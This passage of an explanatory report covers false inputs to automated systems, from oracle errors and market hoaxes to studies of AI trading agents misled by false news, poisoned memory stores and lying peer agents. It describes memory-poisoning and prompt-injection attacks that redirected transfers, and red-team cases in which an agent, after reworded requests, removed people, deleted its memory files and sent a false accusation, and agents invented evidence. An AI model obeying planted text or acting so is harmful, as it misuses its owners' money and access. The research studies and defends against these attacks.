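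As a result, the stored record falsely gave 1.1919 as the rate a week earlier. Adding a week's growth produced a cap of 1.1939, about 2.85% below the true rate, and Aave valued its customers' collateral at the lower figure. This put borrowers who had been just inside the limit outside it, and liquidators took 10,938 wstETH of collateral from 34 accounts. The error was accidental, with no attacker involved, and it left no bad debt.

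The figure of about $26 million in accounts of the incident is the value of the collateral liquidated. The borrowers lost much less. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, put their loss at about 512 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The *Post-Mortem* gives about 499 ether, which is what the liquidators gained. The other 13 ether went to Aave in fees. TokenLogic proposed refunding the borrowers in full, which would cost Aave's treasury about 317 ether after recoveries.

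Aave's contractors disagreed about the cause. The *Post-Mortem* blamed a configuration problem and found no flaw in the underlying design. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply from another firm that monitors risk for Aave, traced the fault to the agent, which had ignored a fixed and well-known limit. This was the agent's first update, and LlamaRisk argued that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the mistake. LlamaRisk had a stake in the matter because it was asking for the power to co-sign such updates, but its point about the trial run is hard to dispute. In a later reply, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility and promised a check that would block any update whose cap fell below the current rate.

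Some Aave members wanted an automatic pause on liquidations whenever the rate dropped suddenly. Chaos Labs resisted, because the cap can block a manipulated rate only if it can be lower than the reported rate. When the reported rate is above the cap, the smart contract cannot use those two numbers alone to distinguish a rate that someone has inflated from a cap that a contractor has set too low.

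### Is it fraud to use a price that the program accepts?

The YieldBlox attack resembles an older one on Mango Markets, a blockchain trading and lending platform that lost about $110 million in October 2022. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. He then used contracts tied to MNGO as collateral to borrow other customers' deposits. Eisenberg did not deny this. His lawyers argued at trial that he had broken no law because Mango had allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*.

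A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025 (TRM Labs, *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*). He set aside the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*). That ruling left open whether the trades were illegal. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that prosecutors could bring the two commodities charges again. They appealed against the wire fraud acquittal, filing their brief on 22 December 2025, and the appeal appears to be still undecided.

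The judge reasoned on the wire fraud charge that Eisenberg had not told Mango anything false. Mango's program measured the value of his collateral automatically, so he never had to state it. Prosecutors said he had implied that the collateral was valuable by pressing the "borrow" button. But Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that using its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay.

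In their appeal, the prosecutors argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay. They add that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they had repaid the loan, and that fraud has never legally required a written contract. They also compare Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans. People controlled Mango's program and paused it after the attack.

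Much depends on whether a trade can itself be a lie. The comparison with a bank works best when a loan applicant types a false income into a form, and Eisenberg typed nothing about the value of MNGO. But a person who trades with himself makes it look as though two independent parties have agreed on a price, and Mango's lending rule relied on that appearance. The prosecutors seem to have the stronger argument, though a court could accept it and still find that the wire fraud statute requires something closer to a statement.

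The ruling also does not go as far as the slogan "code is law", which some of Eisenberg's supporters thought it vindicated. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not treat Mango's permissive code as relevant to the trades Eisenberg made on other platforms. The acquittal rested partly on Mango's lack of terms of service, and another platform could write some. The ruling would probably not help whoever attacked Ostium, because that person submitted false price reports.

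### The false tweet of 2013

Programs that trade on conventional stock exchanges also act on signals that outsiders can falsify, although exchange staff can halt trading and cancel trades. On 23 April 2013 intruders took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once AP and the White House denied the story.

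Many observers blamed programs that scan the news and sell when they find alarming words. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but public trading data do not show which sellers were reacting to the tweet and which to the falling prices. Some programs sell automatically when prices drop, so they could have sold without using any data from Twitter.

The tweet was a case of misused authority, since it came from AP's real account. The share prices that followed were accurate records of real trades, so a trading firm could have verified every price it received that afternoon and found nothing wrong.

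### Spoofing and the flash crash of 2010

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Trading programs use it to predict prices, and many offers to sell suggest that the price is about to fall. Chainlink defines spoofing as posting orders without intending to execute them. If a spoofer posts large sell orders, other programs may lower their prices, and the spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the sell orders. The order book is accurate throughout, because the orders exist and someone could accept them. The other programs' mistake is to treat the orders as evidence that whoever placed them wants to sell.

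Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, did this for years with E-mini futures, which are contracts on the future level of the S&P 500. He pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. He is best known for his supposed part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within half an hour.

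The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Without mentioning Sarao, it focused on a mutual fund company that was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

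High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The volume figures were correct, but the program was designed as if high volume meant plenty of buyers, and that afternoon there weren't. The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's systems automatically paused trading in it for five seconds.

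Five years later the CFTC and the US Justice Department charged Sarao and linked him to the crash. By their count, his program's orders made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders in the E-mini that day. The CFTC argued that his orders helped unbalance the order book, and that the imbalance was one of the conditions that led to the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) examined detailed order records in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They attributed it to the fund's large sale in an already nervous market. Sarao had also switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His guilty plea establishes that he sent false signals to other traders' programs for years, but the evidence that those signals caused the flash crash is weak.

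## What do AI trading agents do when their records or news are false?

The fund's selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed a single number, whereas an AI trading agent reads prices, news and social media posts, looks up which shares it already holds, and uses a language model to decide what to buy or sell. Customers already let such agents trade with real money. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026. Researchers have tested similar agents with false records and news in replayed or simulated markets, where nobody could lose money.

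### False records of an agent's own holdings

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of agent in a backtest, which replays historical prices and calculates what an agent's trades would have earned. The backtest covered October 2025 and about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Each agent started with $5,000 and no shares. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and next steps, while the fixed-sequence agent went through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution every time. The researchers disturbed one component at a time.

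One test added records of trades the agent had never made to the file where it keeps its positions between sessions. At the next session, the agent read them as its own history. The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%. The losses built up gradually, so an owner would have seen a mediocre month and no obvious breakdown.

In another test, the researchers left the stored record correct but changed the reply the agent got when it checked its holdings after a trade. The adaptive agent always read that it held none of one particular stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest holding grew from 26% of the portfolio to 44% on average. Its return also rose, to 9.83%, because the market went up that month, so an owner who looked only at the return would not have noticed the problem.

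The fixed-sequence agent, by contrast, always read that it still had shares to sell, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares, which loses money if the price rises), so the agent built up an ever larger short position in a rising market and lost 61% of its money.

| What the researchers falsified | Adaptive agent's return | Fixed-sequence agent's return |
|---|---|---|
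| Stored position file | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Feedback after each trade | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |
| News and posts | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with false news, no matching clean run |

False feedback did more damage to the fixed-sequence agent than a false file because the agent could never correct the error. After each sale, the next reply still showed the same shares. The buyer's payment agent would behave the same way if the ledger still listed order 117 as unpaid after every payment. A correct log of the trades existed throughout the feedback test, but the agent had no step for comparing it with the feedback.

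### How much a one-month backtest can show

The false reply clearly led the agent to sell repeatedly, so the 61% loss was not bad luck. A loss that large would be unlikely at a real broker, because the agent's positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, and brokers normally refuse or close positions long before that.

The smaller differences are harder to interpret because Yan and colleagues report no repeated runs. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same models several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, but they lasted most of a year. If the gap grows with the square root of time, as in many random processes, it would be about 1.5 points after a single month. The fall from 7.81% to 1.88% is much larger than that, but the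 adaptive agent at times had 39% of its money in one stock, which makes its returns depend more on chance.

The backtest also left out fees and slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the order gets). *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models and found none that fully accounted for trading costs. Leaving out these costs matters less when comparing two runs than when claiming a profit, unless the disturbance makes the agent trade more. In another *TradeTrap* test, tampering with the adaptive agent's instructions raised its trades from 47 to 391.

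### False news

The adaptive agent earned 11.59% over the month with genuine news added to its inputs, and 5.26% with fabricated news and posts. The same agent earned 7.81% with no news, and two models that Wang tested earned as much without their headlines as with them, so some of the gap may be due to luck in the 11.59% result.

The fixed-sequence agent was steadier. It kept only about a quarter of its money invested, and its account never fell more than 1% below its peak. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83% return as close to its clean result, but its clean runs in their other tests returned 0.91% and 0.99%. They give no run of this agent with genuine news, so the effect of the false news on its return is unknown.

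A replay also keeps prices as they were, so the backtest may understate the harm. The agent read about a crisis at a company while its share price carried on as normal, a mismatch that a careful agent might have noticed. In a real market, a successful hoax moves the price, which would look to the agent like confirmation.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's instructions from attacks on the data it is built to use. The hidden line in the recruiter's CV attacked the instructions, because it was meant to make the model abandon its task. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested attacks the data and leaves the task unchanged. The agent is supposed to act on such news, so it can follow all its rules and still do what the attacker wants.

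The researchers kept their main agent simple. It made one call to GPT-4o-mini, an older low-cost model, to choose whether to buy, sell or hold one of 15 US stocks. They wrote 25 false items in five styles, ranging from a single false fact to an invented panel of technical indicators, and ran each item ten times on each stock. They also tried 20 attacks on the agent's instructions. Including follow-up tests, the study covered about 10,000 decisions. An attack counted as a success if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it had without the attack.

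False information changed 62% of decisions, while attacks on the instructions changed 14%. One of the four types of instruction attack relied on tools the agent did not have, and leaving it out raises the 14% to 16%. When the researchers repeated the clean decisions 150 times, none changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

False information can change an agent's decision without causing a loss. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, a single false item left the account between $30 and $125 better off on average, depending on which way it pushed the agent. Ordinary price movements far outweighed the effect of one bad trade.

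The agent seemed to judge news by how it was written. In one test, a false report misled the agent every time, but it never did after the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording, although the claim was the same. Real breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording, so an agent that ignored such reports would miss real events.

### Why the agent's next move mattered

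The invented indicator panels changed 91% of the agent's decisions to hold and 12% of its decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that a panel could give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but could not overturn a decision to buy that the real indicators already supported.

Part of the difference probably comes from how they counted successful attacks. Their example panel points towards buying, so an agent that already planned to buy would not have changed its decision. That counts as a failed attack even if the agent believed every number. The comparison was also between different stocks, because on the test date the agent was about to buy five and hold the other ten.

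The pattern was reversed for false facts, which changed 69% of decisions to hold and every decision to buy, since an agent about to buy has a purchase to cancel. Readers can therefore learn little from a single success rate for an attack unless they also know what the agent would otherwise have done.

Stronger models resisted some of these attacks. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, ignored both the invented panels and the false claims that several sources agreed, probably because it could compare them with the real indicators. It still acted on 93% of the false facts, which it could not check. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials on the five strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every false item that the test marked as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items ran as ordinary headlines. These tests used three to five stocks each, and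 all four models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The arrangement of agents mattered too. On eight stocks, false items changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. They changed 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator that advised a trader, and 74% when three analysts debated and a trader read the debate. The debate gave little protection because all three analysts had read the same false item and the trader saw them agree. With the aggregator, an attack aimed at one particular role might change more than 9% of decisions. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) describes such attacks on a team of trading agents, and Wang and Saxena report its conclusion that no arrangement was inherently robust.

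### The Emulex hoax and other old lies

On 25 August 2000 a press release made three false claims about Emulex, a Californian technology company: the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating its accounts, its chief executive had resigned, and a profit it had reported was really a loss. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) names the author as Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had bet on a fall in Emulex's share price and was losing about $97,000. Jakob emailed the release under an alias to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had recently worked, and claimed to act for Emulex. Internet Wire published it at 9:30 that morning.

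A news service carried the claims about Emulex at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes the share price fell by almost $61, cutting the company's value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading after Emulex told it the release was false, and the shares recovered to close at $105.75. Jakob made more than $241,000 from the hoax. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that he pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud and received 44 months in prison.

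The hoax was a case of misused authority. Internet Wire trusted an email, the news service trusted Internet Wire, and investors trusted the news service. A second outlet repeating the story would not have helped, because it would have relied on the same release.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena presented four old hoaxes to three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model managed 300 shares and received each hoax under a range of market conditions. All three sold all their shares every time they received a version of the fake Emulex press release that named a different company.

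The models responded differently to the false AP tweet of 2013 and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those it replied that the report needed confirmation. It showed no such caution towards the press release, which looked like an official company statement.

Gemini seemed sceptical of the AP tweet partly because it recognised it. Given the original wording, which named Obama, it sold only 28% of the time, and most of the replies in which it didn't sell named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Tests that use famous hoaxes can therefore overstate how well a model spots lies.

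### What the published designs leave out

The same study introduces FARSIGHT, a scheme for rating trading agents on four measures of robustness and five of security. Wang and Saxena used it to rate 15 academic designs based on their published papers. No design earned full marks on any measure of robustness, or on protection against manipulated sources. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and no design both recorded the source of its news and required a second source before acting. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in the study's tests, so a safety check that relies on the model could come too late.

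Seven designs had official code releases. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit each release three times, and settled disagreements between the audits by rereading the code. None of the seven had code outside the language model that enforced a limit on position size or a stop-loss, a rule that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. QuantAgent's release lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. Four releases saved the agent's memory to disk and reused it later without checking its contents, so they share the weakness that the position-file test in *TradeTrap* exploited.

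These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can place a real order. Anyone who connects one to a broker would need to add the missing limits. FARSIGHT did not rate any commercial products, which may already have them. Wang and Saxena sent their ratings to each of the 15 designs' first authors. Only StockAgent's first author replied, acknowledging that the design had not considered these issues.

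### Four hundred agents selling at once

Many agents selling on the same headline can move the market, an effect that a backtest cannot show. To study this, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a true value of $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. Each AI agent manages 300 shares and decides every four minutes whether to trade, based on the probabilities of buying and selling that the researchers had measured for its model.

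The price falls until the value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells. If others sell *r* shares per second, this happens at a fall of about

*r* / 80 dollars.

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 per second, for which the formula gives a fall of $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%. If 400 agents read a false headline, they try to sell nearly as many shares within four minutes, at up to 500 per second, and the formula gives a fall of about $6. The simulated price fell further, by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point, probably because the agents' orders arrived in uneven blocks of 300 shares and the price became more sensitive as it grew volatile.

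The headline caused a flash crash (in this study, a fall of at least 5%) in every run with 400 agents and in about 2% of runs with 100 agents. Agents could also deepen a fall that began with accurate information. A large sale modelled on the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents using DeepSeek, because that model tends to sell when it is losing money.

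With 400 agents, the crash depended on them acting at about the same time. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%. Mixing the three models did not prevent the crash with 400 agents. Wang and Saxena note that their numbers are for a thinly traded stock and that disrupting a busier market would take more agents. Real agents also differ in more ways than the simulation could include.

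### Halts and limits outside the model

The researchers then added three controls. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without consulting the language model. Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it trading once it has lost 3%. The last control makes agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

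| Controls | After a false headline | After a moderate sale | After a sale like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second source worked best against the false headline but did not help with the two sales, where the agents were reacting to real prices. The second source must also be independent of the first. When half of the 400 agents received a false confirmation, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The halt and the hard limits together also prevented those crashes, because they respond to prices and losses regardless of what the agents have read.

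US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the band was 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. The false headline did not trigger this pause in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell with the price and the band moved down too. The sale modelled on 2010 did trigger the pause. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pause reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

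An ordinary stop-loss made matters much worse. When the researchers had agents sell at a 3% loss instead of just stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits, so a stop-loss that protects one investor can be dangerous when hundreds of agents have the same one.

The agents' own trading can trigger the automatic halt when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents triggered it 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these false alarms and still prevented most of the damage.

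Real brokers have controls that neither the backtests nor the uncontrolled simulation included. A US rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A credit limit would probably have stopped the fixed-sequence agent in *TradeTrap* long before it lost 61%, but probably not the 400 agents. Each was selling 300 shares that its customer owned, so no single order would have looked unusual to a broker.

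## Do AI agents notice false memories and false reports from other agents?

The trading agent that found invented trades in its position file had no memory of its own to check them against, because a language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. An agent's apparent memories are text that a program saved earlier and gave back to the model, so a false memory looks just like a true one unless something else contradicts it.

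### How agents store and retrieve memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so agents that need to remember more have a separate store, usually a database or a folder of files. During or after each session, the agent saves some of what happened. When a new task begins, its software picks out entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, along with the user's request.

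Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which entries get into the store:

- Something the agent reads tells it to save a piece of information, and it does.
- The agent has standing instructions to save anything useful, and the model decides what counts.
- The agent summarises a session when it runs out of room or the session ends, and saves the summary.
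- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a procedure that it can reuse.

Researchers have found that agents typically save entries to memory without checking them and keep no reliable record of where each one came from. An agent can therefore save a claim from a web page, retrieve it a week later and treat it as established fact.

A false memory can do more harm than a false ledger entry because an agent can reuse it in later tasks. If the ledger wrongly lists forty crates for order 117, the buyer's agent overpays once. If the agent also saves a note that this seller's counts are always right, it can retrieve that note for every later delivery, even after someone corrects the ledger. The agent may also write new notes that repeat the claim, and these would remain if the original were deleted. If several agents or users share the memory store, the note can reach all of them.

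### ElizaOS: one memory for every user

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that it stores all users' conversations from every platform in one database and feeds parts of them back to the model regardless of which user is asking. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million at the time.

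The researchers sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat platform, that left a false exchange in its memory. When a user on X then asked the agent to send money to one address, it sent the money to another that the researchers had chosen. They used a test network, so nobody lost real money. Warning the model that posts on X might contain harmful instructions had stopped a simpler attack, but it did not stop this one.

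They then built a benchmark of 166 tasks and 685 attack cases covering transfers, trading, and voting in online collectives. They used it to compare false memories with ordinary prompt injection, such as the hidden line in the recruiter's CV. The same malicious request appeared either in a tool result or in text presented as the agent's memory. Only the prompt injections had persuasive framing, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

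The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal on the 135 multi-step tasks, with all three subject areas combined. The warning told the agent to beware of risky instructions in its memory and tools.

| Model | Prompt injection, no warning | False memory, no warning | Prompt injection, with warning | False memory, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 93% | 58% | 92% |
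| GPT-4o | 74% | 95% | 29% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 78% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 75% | 1% | 51% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, almost always ignored the request when it came from a tool, but usually followed it when it came from memory. Patlan and colleagues' single figure for this model's false memories, 55.1%, averages the two conditions above with a third, in which the agent was told to ask the user before any transaction. That instruction lowered the rate to 40%, but it also made some agents fail most of their tasks even when nobody was attacking. GPT-4o completed 25 of the 135 tasks with the instruction and 122 without it.

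According to the researchers, a false memory looks like something the agent has already accepted, so it contains little for the model or a filter for suspicious commands to detect. The best of the three filters they tried missed about half of the false memories.

Training worked better. Patlan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 2,200 examples with false memories and 3,000 ordinary ones. On 31 single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, so a different kind of attack might still succeed.

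The benchmark put each false memory directly into the model's input. Its rates therefore measure what happens after an agent has saved and retrieved a false entry, and many attacks would fail before that point.

### How often does a false entry get that far?

Dash and colleagues tested 3,240 cases in which an agent read planted text during an ordinary task, such as handling email or browsing the web. They checked whether the agent had saved the false information. If it had, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the saved entry changed what the agent did. They used two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and sorted the attacks into six classes.

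| What the planted text contained | OpenClaw saved it | OpenClaw acted on it once saved | HERMES saved it | HERMES acted on it once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A request tied to a common reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated so that a summary would keep it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| An ordinary-looking false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
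| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw changed a later session, against 43% on HERMES, based on multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results. Both agents used the same model, so the difference came from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, which helps it remember what its user wants but also makes it easier to mislead. OpenClaw uses its memory only when the model searches it.

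Of the filters designed for prompt injection, PromptArmor had the best balance of detection and false alarms. It caught 84% of attacks that contained overt signs such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. A false statement about a company's network policy, for example, contains no suspicious wording for a filter to find. Dash and colleagues suggest tighter limits on what agents may save and labelling each memory with its source.

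The study leaves out stores shared by several users, the arrangement that made ElizaOS so vulnerable. In many cases, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text with a label saying it was untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it without one. The rates in a real deployment could be higher.

### How false entries last and spread

An agent may use the same memory for months, so it matters how long a false entry stays active. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed single entries through 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each. They added malicious text to one tool result, normally during the first task, then did not interfere again. They tested five memory systems this way and ran the main tests on GPT-5.6-Luna.

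The table shows results for sequences within one kind of work, such as banking or travel. The last column shows results after an automated process refined the planted text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the agent saved the text | Later tasks in which it came back | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | The same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
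| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Saving a false entry does not always do much harm. Graphiti, for example, stores whole sessions but answers searches with short facts extracted from them. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the malicious text word for word, but the search results did not include it.

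Luna obeyed the unrefined text about as often when it came back from memory as when Luna first read it in a tool result, a little under a quarter of the time in both cases for most systems. Luna therefore doesn't seem to trust its memory much more than its tools in general, unlike Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the ElizaOS benchmark. The refined text worked better from memory. With Letta, Luna obeyed it 26% of the time on first reading and 64% of the time when it came back, partly because the refining process selected text for its effect on later tasks.

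False entries also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed one would save an account of what it had done, and that account repeated the instruction. With refined text, in 20 to 53% of the tasks where the agent retrieved a false entry, it retrieved both the original and a later copy. *MemoryDojo* suggests that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement, even though they all come from the same tool result.

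Planted text influences an agent less when its memory already holds many other entries. When the store held about 50 ordinary conversations and the agent moved between different kinds of work, it obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. With more entries to retrieve from, the agent retrieved the false one less often. But a low rate per task adds up over a long sequence, and with Memora the agent still obeyed the text at least once in 45% of runs.

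### A lying scout and a lone witness

Agents also rely on what other agents tell them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on how its Claude models handle such reports.

In one experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so lies would eventually contradict honest reports. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

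When two scouts disagree about how fast a route is, the agent can tell that one of them is wrong but not which. If a third scout then contradicts one of the two, the agent has good reason to suspect the one contradicted twice. Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies based on this idea. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, while "learn who lies" ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to matching an agent that knows who is lying. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

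The other experiment tested whether agents would listen to an agent that knew something they didn't. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had private facts that should have decided the vote for the better one.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in 17 to 36%, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but had difficulty sharing it with the group. Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members often keep quiet about a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once everyone else seems to agree.

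Making agents more suspicious would help with the scouts but hurt the groups. The agent did better by discounting the scout whose report differed from the others, because that scout was lying. A more suspicious group would also have discounted the member whose information differed from the rest, and that member had the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both problems.

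A finer rule would be for an agent to distrust claims that others contradict but take seriously those that others merely can't confirm. This would probably help in both experiments, but it would also let through any lie about something only the liar could see, such as the number of crates on a loading dock where the buyer has no staff. Anthropic points out that people handle this problem partly through institutions. A trader who lies loses their reputation, and a court gives less weight to a witness with something to gain. Agents don't yet have much that works the same way.

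### What happens among running agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six running agents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the results. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, had access to chat and email, and could rewrite their own memory files.

One agent, Ash, agreed to write a document of rules with a researcher who was not its owner, and saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied every time. It removed people from the chat server and, without being asked, shared the document with other agents. The link in Ash's memory stayed the same while the content it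 pointed to changed, much like the version tags that attackers moved in the Trivy compromise.

Ash also failed because its suspicions in one channel did not carry over to another. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in a channel they had already used, Ash compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicions, so it trusted the display name and deleted its own memory files on request. A researcher later used the same method to get Ash to send a false accusation about a named person to all its email contacts. Sharing memory between channels spreads false entries, as it did in ElizaOS, but it would also have made Ash's earlier suspicions available in the new channel.

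The two Claude agents correctly rejected an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasons were weak. They messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and a real intruder would have controlled that account and said yes. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

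These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The testers got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

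In another test, the testers used three accounts to contact an agent about an audit that didn't exist, and each account named the other two as references. Some agents refused to hand over private information, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Many others checked with the references and then handed it over. Checking was sensible, but the testers controlled every reference.

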